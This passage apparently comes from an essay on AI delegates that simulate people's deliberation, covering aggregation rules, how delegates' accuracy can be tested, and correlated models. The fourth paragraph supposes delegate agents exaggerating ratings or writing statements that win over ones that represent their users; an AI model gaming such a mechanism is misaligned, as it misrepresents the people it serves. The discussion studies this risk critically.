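The parties who sign an agreement are living people, so evidence about which compromises people find fair can help predict which rules they would accept, whatever future deliberators turn out to be like. This evidence can't show that they would still prefer those rules after long reflection, and part of the reason for simulating deliberation is that it may change their minds on such questions.

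The rules would also give different results with more capable deliberators, because the difference depends on the utilities and not on who calculates them. If such deliberators produced the utilities in the example, the weighted sum would still give C nothing and weighted Nash would give it 56. But present models can't show how large the disagreements that remain after ideal reflection would be.

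Accuracy is harder to test. Researchers can compare today's delegates with people's stated views or past behaviour, but a simulated deliberator should sometimes reach conclusions that the person doesn't yet hold. In the study by Anthis and colleagues, people changed their preferred budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points after joining a discussion and 13.9 points after an agent represented them. A delegate that faithfully repeated their original preferences would have been somewhat out of date by then. If a delegate departs from someone's present views, it may have reasoned well or misunderstood the person, and comparing its conclusions with those views can't show which.

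The tests also provide little evidence about deliberators that understand the aggregation rule and can exploit it. Low and colleagues worried that letting agents both write and rank statements would encourage them to write statements that win instead of ones that represent their users. In their comparison, methods that separated the two tasks did worse. That result might not hold for agents that can work out that C can gain 70 points by slightly exaggerating its rating of one plan.

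Even unanimity could be misleading if all the deliberators run on similar models. Repeating the deliberation with different models might not reveal the problem. On Habermolt, agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, wrote opinions as similar to one another as those from the website's own agents.
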